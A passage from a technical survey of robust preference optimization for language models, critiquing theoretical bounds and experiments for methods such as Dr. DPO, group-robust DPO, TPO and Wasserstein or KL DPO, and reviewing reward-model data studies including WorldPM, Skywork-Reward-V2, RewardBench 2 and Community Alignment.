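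The finite-sample theorem for Dr. DPO adds an error term that falls as $n^{-1/2}$ but contains $e^{r/\beta'}$, where r is the range of h. With r = 2, lowering β′ from 1 to 0.5 multiplies the comparisons needed for the same error term by about 55. The theorem is stated as a bound on the loss under a distribution within a given KL divergence of the data. The bound can hold for the favourable distribution that the weights define, but not for every distribution within that divergence, because these include the training distribution, whose ordinary DPO loss is never below the Dr. DPO loss. The theorem therefore doesn't limit the loss under a less favourable test distribution.

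### The group with the highest loss

Sometimes the developer knows that users fall into groups but not how common each will be. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, minimise the DPO loss of whichever group is worst off:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{g}\ L_g(\theta)\;=\;\min_\theta\ \max_{\alpha}\ \sum_g\alpha_g L_g(\theta),$$

where the weights α are non-negative and sum to one. The uncertainty set consists of all mixtures of the groups. At each step the algorithm draws a comparison, multiplies its group's weight by a factor that grows with the loss, rescales the weights to sum to one, and takes a gradient step in proportion to the group's weight. To make up for unequal sizes, it scales both updates by $n/n_g$, where $n_g$ is the number of comparisons from group g. A group with 100 of 10,000 comparisons comes up in 1% of the steps, and each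 of its comparisons counts 100 times as much.

Every comparison needs a group label. The method also adds the group to the prompt, so the user's group must be known when the policy answers. With that information and enough features, the policy can learn a different preference for each group. If the prompt omits the group, the policy has to compromise between groups that disagree. Suppose one group prefers A to B 80% of the time and another does 30% of the time. The second group has the higher loss at any positive gap between A and B, and the first has the higher loss at any negative gap. Minimizing the higher loss therefore gives a gap of 0, whether the first group makes up 80% of users or 20%.

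Further training can't always help the group with the highest loss. A group that splits 90/10 on every pair has a loss of 0.33 when the policy fits it perfectly, and a group that splits 60/40 has a loss of 0.67. The second group keeps the higher weight even though nothing remains to learn about it. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that the objective can lower average performance and offer a version that trades off worst-group and average loss. They also report no significant advantage from the objective when groups are balanced and equally hard to learn.

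For log-linear policies, the excess worst-group loss falls as $T^{-1/2}$, where $T$ is the number of steps. $T$ can be far larger than the number of labels, so this bound doesn't show how many labels a group needs. With 100 comparisons from a group, the algorithm can drive the loss on those 100 close to its minimum and still estimate the group's preferences poorly.

A developer without group labels can cluster the text, as Jian and Yang do in their experiments. But people who write similar prompts may want different answers, so the clusters may not match the groups that matter.

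### A separate budget for each kind of shift

TPO gives the adversary three budgets. With $P_g(v\mid x)$ for the response pairs v that group g's labellers saw, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\omega}\ \sum_g\omega_g\ \max_{Q_g}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q_g,\ v\sim P_g(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\max_{q}\ \mathbb{E}_{\ell\sim q}\big[\text{DPO loss}\big]\Big].$$

ω is the mix of groups, $Q_g$ is the distribution of prompts within a group, and q is the distribution of the label $\ell$ for a given pair. Each has its own radius, and choosing one doesn't restrict the others, so training can solve the innermost maximum first and work outward. For single labels, the innermost maximum has the closed form $\varphi(M)+\rho\max(M,0)$.

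To handle shifts in prompts, TPO perturbs the prompt's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model, and subtracts a penalty for the squared size of the perturbation. Finding the worst perturbation takes several steps of gradient ascent for every comparison, so this part of TPO needs the most computation. The perturbed embedding stays close to that of a prompt already in the data. A small perturbation may have the same effect as rephrasing a billing question, but it won't turn that question into one about data protection.

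The group weights can differ from the training proportions by a total-variation distance of at most their own radius. With a radius of 0.1, a group that supplies 1% of the data can get up to 11% of the weight, whereas the worst-group objective can give it 100%.

Jian and Yang prove a bound on parameter error for m groups and a fixed penalty on the prompt perturbation. With probability at least 1 − δ,

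$$\|\theta_n-\theta^*\|^2\;\le\;\frac{4}{\gamma\lambda}\,\max_g\,\frac{2A_g\sqrt d+K_g\sqrt{\tfrac12\log(2m/\delta)}}{\sqrt{n_g}} .$$

$K_g$ is the largest possible robust loss, and $A_g$ equals $K_g$ up to a constant and a logarithm. The bound on the squared parameter error falls as $n_{\min}^{-1/2}$, where $n_{\min}$ is the size of the smallest group, so the bound on the parameter error falls as $n_{\min}^{-1/4}$. The parameters θ* are those TPO would find with unlimited data, and they may not be right for the test users.

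Suppose 100 of 10,000 comparisons come from the smallest group. The factor $n_{\min}^{-1/4}$ is then 0.32, compared with 0.10 if all 10,000 counted. Halving the bound on parameter error takes 1,600 comparisons from that group. The developer needs 1,500 new labels if they all come from that group, but if new labels arrive in the old proportions, the whole dataset has to grow to 160,000.

The maximum over groups can exaggerate the problem. If the adversary can raise the small group's weight only to 11%, then the group's sampling error also enters the total loss with a weight of at most 11%. Using these weights in the bound replaces $100^{-1/2}=0.1$ with

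$$0.11\times0.1+0.89\times0.01\approx0.02,$$

so the bound on parameter error shrinks by a factor of 2.2. The smallest group sets the whole bound only if the adversary can give it most of the weight.

The theorem's bound is numerically as loose as the earlier ones. With β = 0.1, B = 1, λ = 0.1, ρ = 0.1, two groups and 95% confidence, the second term alone allows a parameter error above 2, the largest possible error, unless the smallest group has over 30 million comparisons. The coverage condition is also stricter than before, because every allowed mix of groups must cover all the features, even after the worst perturbation of the prompts.

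### What a narrow set leaves out

A label set is less conservative than a total-variation set of the same radius over whole distributions. Shifting the labels of every pair by at most ρ shifts the whole distribution by at most ρ, so the label set lies inside the total-variation set and its worst case can't be worse. The total-variation set also contains distributions that concentrate the entire shift on a few pairs. If one pair makes up 1% of the data, a radius of 0.01 is enough to make its votes unanimous for either response.

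The difference grows when the expected shift is large. A whole-distribution set that covers a shift from 99/1 to 50/50 prompts also covers a change of 49 percentage points in every vote share. A change that large can erase or reverse any preference that is not nearly unanimous. Separate radii let a developer allow for a large change in prompts but only a small one in labels.

But a label set offers no reliable protection when the prompts change. In the billing example, a radius of 0.1 around the vote shares reduces the gap for long answers from 0.83 to 0.39, which is closer to the best compromise of 0.20, but only by luck. If the data-protection customers had preferred long answers 90% of the time, the best compromise would have been 1.39, and the label set would have moved the gap away from it, from 0.86 to 0.41. The case for DPO-PRO is weak on this point, because more data reduce uncertainty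 about the prompts in training, but you can't learn from them what customers will ask next year.

None of the narrow sets addresses response shift either, because the loss still depends only on the response pairs in the dataset. If every comparison is between A and B, two policies that differ only in how often they produce C have the same loss under any change in the labels or in the proportions of groups. A developer concerned about response shift still needs pessimism, a KL penalty on sampled responses or new comparisons.

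The developer has to choose the radius. For label shift, votes from test users on some of the training pairs would show how far preferences have moved. The developer can also train on those votes, which, unlike a larger radius, show the direction in which preferences moved.

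## Experiments with simulated preference shift

When a reward model supplies the labels, experimenters can set the difference between training and test preferences exactly, which they can't do with human labellers. In such experiments, robust training often beats plain DPO after a shift. But some of the advantage also appears without a shift, and some comes from weak baselines.

### Mixing two rewards

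The usual design takes two rewards, such as scores for anger and fear, and mixes them with a weight α:

$$r_\alpha(x,y)=\alpha\,r_1(x,y)+(1-\alpha)\,r_2(x,y).$$

The experimenter labels the training pairs at one value of α and scores the trained policy at other values. In their emotion task, Xu and colleagues sample each label from the Bradley–Terry model, so the labels satisfy the theorems' assumption by construction.

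Suppose one response is entirely fearful (fear 1, anger 0) and the other entirely angry, and α is the weight on anger. The reward gap in favour of the fearful response is then 1 − 2α. At a training weight of 0.1 the gap is 0.8, and 69% of labels favour the fearful response. At a test weight of 0.7 the gap is −0.4, and only 40% do. This is almost exactly the earlier example of a pair on which 70% of labellers but 40% of test users prefer A. If both rewards are linear in the features, with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, the correct reward weights move by

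$$|\alpha_{\text{test}}-\alpha_{\text{train}}|\;\|w_1-w_2\|,$$

so the shift bias is proportional to the change in α.

The average score of a fixed policy is α times its average $r_1$ plus (1 − α) times its average $r_2$. This is linear in α, so a plot with seven test weights contains only two independent numbers per policy. A policy that beats another at both α = 0 and α = 1 also beats it at every weight in between, including the training weight, so its advantage cannot be due to robustness alone.

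A policy can also produce a flat line just by staying close to the reference policy. In the two-response example, suppose the reference policy produces each response half the time. With unlimited labels at α = 0.1, DPO with β = 0.1 almost always produces the fearful response, which scores 0.90 at the training weight and 0.10 at a test weight of 0.9. With β = 1, the scores are 0.65 and 0.35. The reference policy, with no preference training, scores 0.50 at both weights. Robust training may flatten the line in the same way as a larger β or an earlier stop would, so a convincing experiment needs one of those as a control.

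The design can measure the direction and size of an effect under a known shift, but not how people's preferences change. Two groups of real users may disagree about something that neither reward measures, and their choices may not follow the Bradley–Terry model.

### From fear to anger

For their emotion task, Xu and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model to score short texts for sadness, joy, love, anger and fear. A second GPT-2 model, fine-tuned on the same texts, was the policy to align. They sampled two completions for each prompt and labelled the pairs using a mix of the two scores for anger and fear, with a weight of 0.1 on anger and the rest on fear. For testing, they increased the weight on anger. They repeated the experiment with a geometric mix, $r_1^{\alpha}r_2^{1-\alpha}$, which gives a low score to any completion that lacks either emotion.

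The experiments compared plain DPO with two robust methods. Wasserstein DPO adds a penalty on how steeply the loss changes when a training example changes slightly. KL DPO weights each preference comparison in proportion to $e^{\text{loss}/\tau}$, so badly fitted comparisons count more, and a smaller τ increases the difference in weight.

Plain DPO did best when the test weight was close to the training weight, and its score fell sharply as the test weight moved towards anger. The scores of both robust methods stayed roughly level over the whole range and were higher than DPO's under shift. These results held for both ways of mixing.

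Robust training would ideally produce this flat line, but a policy that had moved less from the reference would look much the same. Comparing the line's height with the reference policy's score can distinguish the two cases. The scorer rates each emotion separately, so a single completion can score well on both, and a policy that had learned to write such completions would score above the reference at every test weight.

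### Several objectives from one reward model

The second task uses larger models and more realistic prompts. Xu and colleagues took prompts from HelpSteer2, a public dataset, and sampled two completions per prompt from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. They labelled the completions using ArmoRM, a reward model that rates a response on 19 objectives, such as honesty, verbosity and safety, and then combines the ratings into one score. Each set of labels used two equally weighted objectives: truthfulness and complexity, helpfulness and coherence, or correctness and helpfulness. They trained all models for four epochs.

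Xu and colleagues then scored every policy on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, honesty and ArmoRM's overall score. Wasserstein DPO and KL DPO beat plain DPO on all five in all three settings. They attribute this to the two methods' robustness against a shift in the reward.

The third setting suggests another explanation. Its two training objectives, correctness and helpfulness, are among the five test objectives. The robust policies beat DPO on both, and therefore on the equal mix that DPO was trained to maximise, where there is no preference shift between training and test. In additional tests, with training at α = 0.5 on honesty and complexity, the robust methods also clearly outperformed DPO as the test mix moved towards either objective alone. If that holds at both endpoints, they also beat DPO at 0.5, again without a shift, by the average of the two margins.

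Better performance on the training reward is a benefit, but it has more to do with overfitting than with shift. Four epochs may be too many for plain DPO, which did best when stopped after two in another of the experiments. The test objectives also come from ArmoRM, the same reward model that produced the labels. If a policy learns a style that ArmoRM overrates in general, its scores can rise on several objectives, including ones not used in training.

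### How much a weak baseline adds

The third task has no mixing weight. For each HelpSteer2 prompt, Xu and colleagues generated ten responses and paired the two with the highest and lowest ArmoRM scores. They tested the trained models on the Open LLM Leaderboard v2, a set of six benchmarks for instruction following, knowledge and reasoning. The benchmarks score answers against fixed criteria, so this task mainly tests whether preference training preserves other abilities.

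The largest gains came from KL DPO on the Llama model with 8 billion parameters. On IFEval, which checks whether a response obeys explicit instructions, plain DPO scored 62% and KL DPO scored 72% or 75%, depending on τ. On MATH, a set of hard math problems, plain DPO scored 3% and KL DPO scored 22% or 24%.

A MATH score of 3% is suspicious, because the model with 1 billion parameters scored 8% with plain DPO. Jian and Yang's results offer a check, because they trained the same three base models with plain DPO and tested them on the same six benchmarks.

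| Model and benchmark | Plain DPO, Xu and colleagues | Plain DPO, Jian and Yang | KL DPO, Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, IFEval | 48% | 51.3% | 53–56% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MATH | 8% | 8.1% | 8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, IFEval | 55% | 61.5% | 74% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 8% | 21.4% | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IFEval | 62% | 75.4% | 72–75% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 3% | 19.5% | 22–24% |

Jian and Yang took their prompts from UltraFeedback, whereas Xu and colleagues used HelpSteer2. Jian and Yang trained for one epoch instead of two, with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, a batch size of 64 and β = 0.1. Both groups used ArmoRM to select the best and worst of several responses to each prompt.

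Against the stronger baseline, KL DPO's gain on IFEval disappears at 8 billion parameters, and its gain on MATH shrinks from about 20 points to between 2.5 and 4.5. At 3 billion, its gain on IFEval shrinks from 19 points to 12.5, and on MATH it goes from 11 points ahead to about 2 behind. This comparison is not controlled, because KL DPO might also have improved with the other recipe. Still, on the largest model, changing the recipe raised plain DPO's scores by 13 points on IFEval and 16 on MATH, nearly as much as the gains that Xu and colleagues attribute to robustness.

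KL DPO may protect a model from a harsh training recipe because of how it weights comparisons. The two larger models used τ values of 0.005 and 0.01. At τ = 0.005, a comparison with a loss of 0.65 gets about 22,000 times the weight of one with a loss of 0.60. Pairs that the policy already fits then have almost no influence, whereas plain DPO continues to widen their reward gaps. KL DPO's weighting would therefore limit overfitting whether or not the preferences later shift.

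Jian and Yang trained the 1-billion-parameter model with Wasserstein DPO and with plain DPO, using the same recipe for both. Wasserstein DPO averaged 28.0% over the six benchmarks and plain DPO 28.3%. On IFEval, Wasserstein DPO scored 47.9% and plain DPO 51.3%. Wasserstein DPO had scored higher in the original experiments, with 49% or 52% against 48%, but that advantage did not carry over, though differences this small may be noise.

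Jian and Yang's method, TPO, also improves less on the stronger baseline. On the 8-billion-parameter model, TPO with its best settings beat plain DPO by 4.2 points on IFEval and 1.4 on MATH.

### Four kinds of shift on two small models

Jian and Yang also rebuilt the emotion task to test shifts separately. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B on the emotion texts, used the first four tokens of each text as a prompt, and sampled eight completions. A reward with a weight of 0.2 on anger and 0.8 on fear picked the best and worst of the eight as the preferred and rejected response. The test measured how often the trained policy ranked such pairs correctly, without shift and under four shifts:

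- the shares of six clusters of texts changed from between 3% and 40% each to equal shares;
- a synonym replaced at most one word of each prompt;
- the weight on anger rose from 0.2 to 0.8;
- all three changes happened at once.

The table compares plain DPO with Wasserstein DPO. Each entry is the average accuracy in percent over three runs with different random seeds.

| Test condition | Qwen, plain DPO | Qwen, Wasserstein DPO | Llama, plain DPO | Llama, Wasserstein DPO |
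|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 86.9 | 84.9 | 88.8 | 87.5 |
| Groups | 81.8 | 82.7 | 88.2 | 87.2 |
| Prompts | 83.2 | 85.1 | 87.8 | 87.8 |
| Preferences | 82.9 | 84.0 | 86.9 | 85.3 |
| All three | 82.6 | 84.2 | 87.4 | 86.7 |

On Qwen, Wasserstein DPO scored 2 points lower than plain DPO without shift and 0.9 to 1.9 points higher under each shift, which supports the claims of Xu and colleagues. On Llama it never beat plain DPO, although the difference under prompt shift was only 0.03 points. Results varied more between runs on Llama, and most of the deficits there could be due to chance. The clearest deficit was under preference shift, the condition for which Xu and colleagues proposed the method. It was nearly three standard errors, but with three runs per method it is still weak evidence.

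The preference shift was milder than a change from 0.2 to 0.8 suggests. It lowered the accuracy of plain DPO on Qwen by 3.9 points, about as much as replacing single words with synonyms did (3.7 points). If a policy ranks 86.9% of pairs correctly and the shift reverses the labels of a random share s of them, accuracy falls by 0.74s. A loss of 3.9 points therefore corresponds to reversing about 5% of the labels. The same calculation gives about 2% for Llama.

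The way Jian and Yang chose the pairs probably explains this. If the test pairs again contain the best and worst of eight completions, an angry completion will often be paired with one that is neither angry nor fearful. The angry one has the higher reward at both weights, so the training preferences are already correct for these pairs. Xu and colleagues used two completions without selecting them, which leaves more pairs of an angry completion and a fearful one. Jian and Yang's choice of pairs also removes the randomness from the labels, so the Bradley–Terry model doesn't describe them.

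TPO had the highest average accuracy in every condition on both models. Judging whether this reflects robustness requires comparing its gain under shift with its gain without shift. Jian and Yang added two larger models, which allows this comparison in four cases.

| Model | Accuracy of plain DPO without shift | Gain from TPO without shift | Average gain from TPO over the four shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
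| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 86.9% | 0.1 points | 2.6 points |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 78.6% | 1.1 points | 4.0 points |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 88.8% | 1.8 points | 1.1 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 85.2% | 5.3 points | 5.2 points |

On the Qwen models, most of the gain appears only under shift, as one would expect from a robust method. On the Llama models, the gain is as large or larger without shift, so TPO seems to be a better way to train those models in general. Jian and Yang chose the radii by accuracy on unshifted validation data, which favours settings that help everywhere. The larger model in each family also had a weaker baseline and a larger gain. Jian and Yang attribute this to headroom, but a training recipe that suits the larger models less well would produce the same pattern.

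The part of TPO designed for a particular shift did not always help most against it. On Qwen under preference shift, accuracy was 85.0% when training with only the perturbed prompts and 83.3% with only the label set. Under group shift, average accuracy was about 83% with any single part, but the worst group's accuracy was 80.4% with perturbed prompts and 76.8% with group weights. The perturbations may act as general regularisation. The largest group radius that Jian and Yang tried, 0.2, was also too small to cover the test, because moving from the training proportions to equal ones shifts 32% of the weight.

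In a separate experiment, Jian and Yang flipped between 10% and 40% of the training labels and tested on clean ones. When the flips were random, the loss that Ray Chowdhury and colleagues designed for random flips at a known rate did best, even though the highest rate it could assume was 20%. TPO's label set generally improved on plain DPO and was competitive with Dr. DPO. When the flips targeted the pairs with the largest reward gaps, Dr. DPO did well at low flip rates, and TPO, which places a general limit on confidence, did best at high ones.

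### Online training with simulated labels

A reward model can also score new responses during training. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (Sahu and Wells, 2026) combines this with robust training. Its method, DRO-REBEL, is a robust form of REBEL that minimises the worst-case squared error in the reward gaps over a Wasserstein, KL or chi-squared uncertainty set.

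Sahu and Wells tested DRO-REBEL on the emotion and ArmoRM tasks of Xu and colleagues, and added a test on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness. The added test is zero-shot, so the policy gets no further training on the new dataset. They report that DRO-REBEL outperformed earlier robust and non-robust methods on unseen mixtures of preferences, and across model sizes and dataset scales.

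In these experiments, a gain over offline DPO doesn't isolate the effect of robustness, because DRO-REBEL also trains on new responses in every round and uses numerical reward gaps instead of yes-or-no labels. Ordinary REBEL shares both of those features but doesn't train against a worst case, so only a comparison with it isolates the effect of robust training.

That comparison should also use the same number of rounds. Each round of ordinary REBEL makes the policy follow the reward more strongly, which will usually serve test users worse if they disagree with that reward. A robust method that made smaller updates could then look better after many rounds only because it had changed the policy less.

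Kim and colleagues compared on-policy training with off-policy training, in which the responses do not come from the current policy, on practical alignment tasks. On-policy DPO and their corrected methods for learning from reward gaps outperformed the off-policy versions and improved steadily from round to round. Some existing methods got worse with more rounds. These results agree with their theory of improving coverage.

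A learner that receives new labels every round should improve even if coverage stays the same, so steady improvement alone would not confirm that explanation. A comparison that gives the off-policy learner the same total number of labels is more informative. Either way, the gains concern response shift rather than preference shift.

### Measuring the rate in n

Jian and Yang never vary the number of comparisons or plot parameter error against it, so their experiments can't test their bound, in which parameter error falls as $n^{-1/4}$, where $n$ is the size of the smallest group. The main experiments of Xu and colleagues vary the test weight, the strength of robustness and the number of epochs, and don't measure an exponent either.

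Xu and colleagues prove a bound of order $n^{-1/4}$ on the parameter error of both their methods, while Sahu and Wells claim a bound of order $n^{-1/2}$ for the same methods. Experiments in which one method outperforms another at every dataset size $n$ can't show which exponent is right, because either exponent is compatible with that result.

Simulated labels would make a direct test easy to run. An experimenter could train a log-linear policy many times at each of three dataset sizes (1,000, 4,000 and 16,000 comparisons) and measure how far its parameters are from those the same method finds with several million. Between 1,000 and 16,000 comparisons, the error would halve at the slower rate and fall to a quarter at the faster rate. Measuring the distance to the best parameters for a different α would also show the level at which shift bias stops the error from falling further.

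The test is harder to run on a whole language model because different weights can produce the same policy, which makes the distance between weights a poor measure of error. Training only the last layer avoids this problem, and so does measuring the error in predicted reward gaps. If the error fell as $n^{-1/2}$, the slower bound would be loose for that task.

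## Evidence from human comparisons and production training

Simulated labels are useful only as far as they resemble people's. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people from 52 countries talk to four language models without knowing which was which, then had GPT-4o repeat the experiment while playing each participant. The simulated users ranked the four models much as the people did overall. But their agreement with participants' individual judgements fell far below the limit set by people's own consistency, and the position of a response influenced them more than it influenced people. Simulation can therefore help rank training methods, but measuring how much people disagree still requires data from people.

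### What accuracy on held-out comparisons measures

Nobody knows the true reward behind human labels, so researchers can't compute parameter error or the value gap. Most instead report accuracy, which is the share of held-out comparisons in which the model gives the labeller's preferred response a higher reward.

A reward model's accuracy depends only on which response it scores higher, not on the size of the difference. Suppose the true reward gap between two responses is 1, the reference policy produces them equally often, and β = 1. Reward models that learn gaps of 1 and 5 both have an accuracy of 73%, the highest possible on this pair. But the first gives the best policy, while the second gives a policy with a penalised value gap of 0.28, worse than the reference policy's 0.12.

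Accuracy also covers only the responses in the test set, so it can miss errors on responses a trained policy comes to favour.

### Fifteen million forum votes

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, studied how preference learning improves with data. They took 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer forums, and treated the answer with more net votes as the preferred one. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on these pairs, using each pair once, and tracked the Bradley–Terry loss on three kinds of test:

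- On responses with deliberate flaws, such as an inserted factual error, the loss fell as a power of the number of pairs at every model size.
- On questions with a correct answer, only the largest model improved on all six tests. The 7-billion model improved slightly on two and got worse on some harder ones, and the smallest improved on none.
- On the preferences of people or of GPT-4, the loss soon levelled off or rose at every model size.

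The second result suggests a limit of the model class, and the third looks like preference shift between forum voters and the test labellers. For example, chatbot users and GPT-4 tended to favour longer, more heavily formatted responses, while the reward models relied less on length and formatting as training went on. Adjusting for these features made the largest model's advantage clearer, but more data still didn't help.

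The number of pairs needed also depended on the judge. Wang and colleagues used the 72-billion-parameter model to pick the best of 256 responses to each prompt. On AlpacaEval, the chosen responses scored highest when the model had trained on 600,000 pairs. On Arena Hard, whose judge is told to value concise answers, scores kept rising until 10 million pairs.

Rare patterns took longest to learn, a difference that overall accuracy would hide. On validation pairs in which the longer answer had won, accuracy reached 82% very early and stayed there. On the rarer pairs in which the shorter answer had won, it started at 57% and rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training pairs.

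### Seven thousand pairs or eight hundred thousand

Wang and colleagues also trained reward models on three ordinary preference datasets of very different sizes. The table gives the accuracy, adjusted for length and formatting, of the 7-billion-parameter model without training on forum votes.

| Training data | Pairs | Chatbot users' choices | Correct answers on MMLU-Pro | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
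| HelpSteer2 | 7,000 | 63.3% | 63.6% | 72.7% |
| UltraFeedback | 100,000 | 63.2% | 65.6% | 69.7% |
| RLHFlow | 800,000 | 66.2% | 68.0% | 62.9% |

With more than 100 times as many pairs, accuracy on users' choices was 3 points higher, but accuracy on harmlessness was 10 points lower. The datasets also differ in prompts, responses and labellers, so these results don't form a scaling curve. For example, trained human annotators labelled HelpSteer2, whereas a language model labelled UltraFeedback. But the results do show that a developer can't predict accuracy from the number of pairs alone.

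Starting from the model trained on forum votes raised accuracy in predicting users' choices by 1.6 points when the new dataset was HelpSteer2 and by 0.6 points when it was RLHFlow, which is larger. Old comparisons from other people helped less when there was more new data, as the theory for combining two groups of labellers would predict.

### When better labels matter more than extra labels

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, gathered 40 million public comparisons and kept 26 million after checking them, mostly with language models guided by human labels. In an experiment on an early version with 16 million pairs, adding checked pairs improved on the starting model, but adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not. A model with 8 billion parameters, trained on about 290,000 pairs from the checked mixture, outperformed the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion.

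Random labelling errors alone can't easily explain why the unchecked data failed. Suppose 35% of the labels were random flips, roughly the share of pairs that Liu and colleagues discarded from the full collection. Then 12 million such pairs would still be worth about 1.1 million clean ones, by the factor $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ from the theory of noisy labels. More likely explanations are systematic errors, which don't average out, or extra pairs that resemble those already in the training data.

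The checking method also made a large difference. Liu and colleagues had the same annotators check three similar subsets in different ways, then measured the average benchmark score of the resulting reward models.

| What annotators had | Average score | Gain over the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also a description of the task and labelling guidelines | 72.1 | 1.1 |
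| Also search engines, code execution and language models | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Before the checks, models trained on the three subsets differed by up to 0.6 points, so the gain of 0.4 could be chance, but the gain of 3.2 is unlikely to be. However, search engines and code execution help annotators find out which response is correct, and many of the benchmark questions have correct answers, so the result is weaker evidence about matters of taste.

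Even so, preference predictions can improve with more data. On chatbot users' choices, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 77.3%, while its predecessor of the same size, trained on about 80,000 pairs, scored 62.2%. That is a gain of roughly 1.8 points per doubling of the data, although the training recipe also changed. Wang and colleagues drew one of their preference tests from the same benchmark and found no gain from more forum votes. The plateau therefore seems to come from the choice of labellers rather than from the subjectivity of preferences. Liu and colleagues' public pool combines more than 40 sources, some of which may resemble the test data.

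### New prompts, and robust training on real data

Prompt shift can reduce accuracy surprisingly little. Wang and colleagues trained one 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from all of StackExchange and another on pairs from its mathematics forum alone. On chatbot users' choices, which cover many topics, the two models scored 62.8% and 62.9% respectively. A model trained on the same number of pairs from Reddit scored 55.1%. The qualities that make one answer better than another may be similar enough across topics for a single reward to work, as in the theory's case where prompt shift leaves the correct θ unchanged.

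Mandal and colleagues tested whether robust training helps when the test data come from a different source than the training data. They trained Gemma (2 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion) on the public Unified-Feedback dataset. One test was *RewardBench* (2024), a benchmark of preferred and rejected responses in chat, safety and reasoning. The table shows the accuracy of Gemma reward models trained on 400,000 comparisons, averaged over five runs.

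| Radius ρ | Chat | Harder chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain training) | 96.5% | 45.0% | 81.0% | 66.8% | 72.3% |
| 0.1 | 96.6% | 44.3% | 80.8% | 68.9% | 72.7% |
| 0.2 | 97.1% | 42.5% | 80.9% | 71.4% | 72.9% |
| 0.4 | 87.2% | 33.5% | 71.2% | 52.1% | 61.0% |
| 1.0 | 60.6% | 32.3% | 48.2% | 44.7% | 46.4% |

The largest average gain was 0.6 points, about one standard error. At ρ = 0.2, accuracy rose 4.6 points on reasoning (about two standard errors) and fell 2.5 points on harder chat (more than three). Robust training shifted accuracy between categories more than it raised the average. Mandal and colleagues also report a gain of 23 points on one group of reasoning questions at ρ = 0.4, but that figure comes from a single run in which every group of reasoning questions scored between 71% and 85%, far above the five-run average of 52%.

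Robust DPO did better, both with and without shift. With ρ = 0.8, accuracy rose most, by 3.5 points, on held-out Unified-Feedback comparisons, where there was no shift. It rose by 1.4 points on HHH-Alignment, a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and by 2.4 on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn conversations. Mandal and colleagues took their training settings from earlier work with little tuning, so plain DPO might have matched robust DPO with better settings. A third method, robust reinforcement learning on 5,000 examples, changed accuracy by less than 2 points, with no consistent trend as ρ varied.

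### From an accurate reward model to a good policy

A reward model's high benchmark accuracy does not guarantee a good policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models of the time, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse policies. Liu and colleagues later found that raising the RewardBench score from about 80% to above 90% did not reliably improve results on other benchmarks.

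*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased questions from real users. In most categories, a reward model has to pick the one right response out of four. Leading models score about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench, and one 27-billion-parameter Skywork model fell from 94.3% to 75.3%. Part of the drop comes from the format. If its errors were independent, a model that wins 94.3% of pairs would beat three wrong responses only 84% of the time. New prompts and harder questions would then explain the remaining 9 points.

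Malik and colleagues then used reward models in two ways. The first was best-of-16 sampling, in which the policy generates 16 responses and the reward model picks one. Across 113 reward models, benchmark score correlated with performance on this task at 0.87. They also used 17 reward models to train policies with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. In the PPO test, well-matched reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similarly good policies.

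However, results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different base models, or when the reward model was trained on different prompts than PPO used. Some reward models with top benchmark scores barely improved the policy. Since changing the base model can have this effect, a reward model's usefulness depends on more than the comparisons used to train it.

The difference between the two uses fits the theory of coverage. Best-of-16 sampling can make a response at most 16 times as likely. The PPO experiments used β = 0.05. If rewards span a range of 1, the closed form then allows a factor of up to $e^{20}$, about 485 million. PPO can therefore find and amplify errors on responses that best-of-16 sampling would almost never produce.

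### Labellers from different countries

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, collected ratings from 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Participants wrote their own prompts, and their topics varied somewhat with who they were. This design suits a study of what different people want from a chatbot, but it mixes prompt shift with preference shift because only one person rated the responses to each prompt.

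In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) separate the two by showing many people the same responses. Their Community Alignment dataset contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For 2,582 of its prompts, at least ten people judged the same set of responses. Ten votes are enough to find strong disagreement, but the standard error on an even split is about 16 percentage points, so estimating the size of a shift requires pooling many prompts.

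They also surveyed 15,000 people in the same countries, giving each participant 20 of 60 everyday prompts. The possible answers leaned towards secular or traditional values, or towards self-expression or security. In every country the average preference was near the middle, but many people leaned each way on both scales. Labels from a user's own country therefore don't remove preference shift for an individual user, though they may reduce it for the average one.

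The same study found that when language models generated four responses to a prompt independently, only 15% of the sets included a response with traditional values. Asking one model to write four responses that represent diverse values raised this to 60%. If each of these sets contains exactly one such response, three of its six pairs compare that response with something else, so the share of informative pairs rises from about 7.5% to 30%.

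To test the effect on training, Zhang and colleagues used the PRISM prompts and had GPT-4o label each pair according to one chosen value. Models trained on independently generated responses expressed that value hardly more often than before, while those trained on the diverse sets beat the originals in about 70% to 90% of comparisons. Drawing responses from 21 models instead of one did not solve the problem. Because the labels are simulated, the experiment shows what a learner can find out from the responses, not what any group of people prefers.

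Other studies give an idea of what it costs to train on the wrong labellers:

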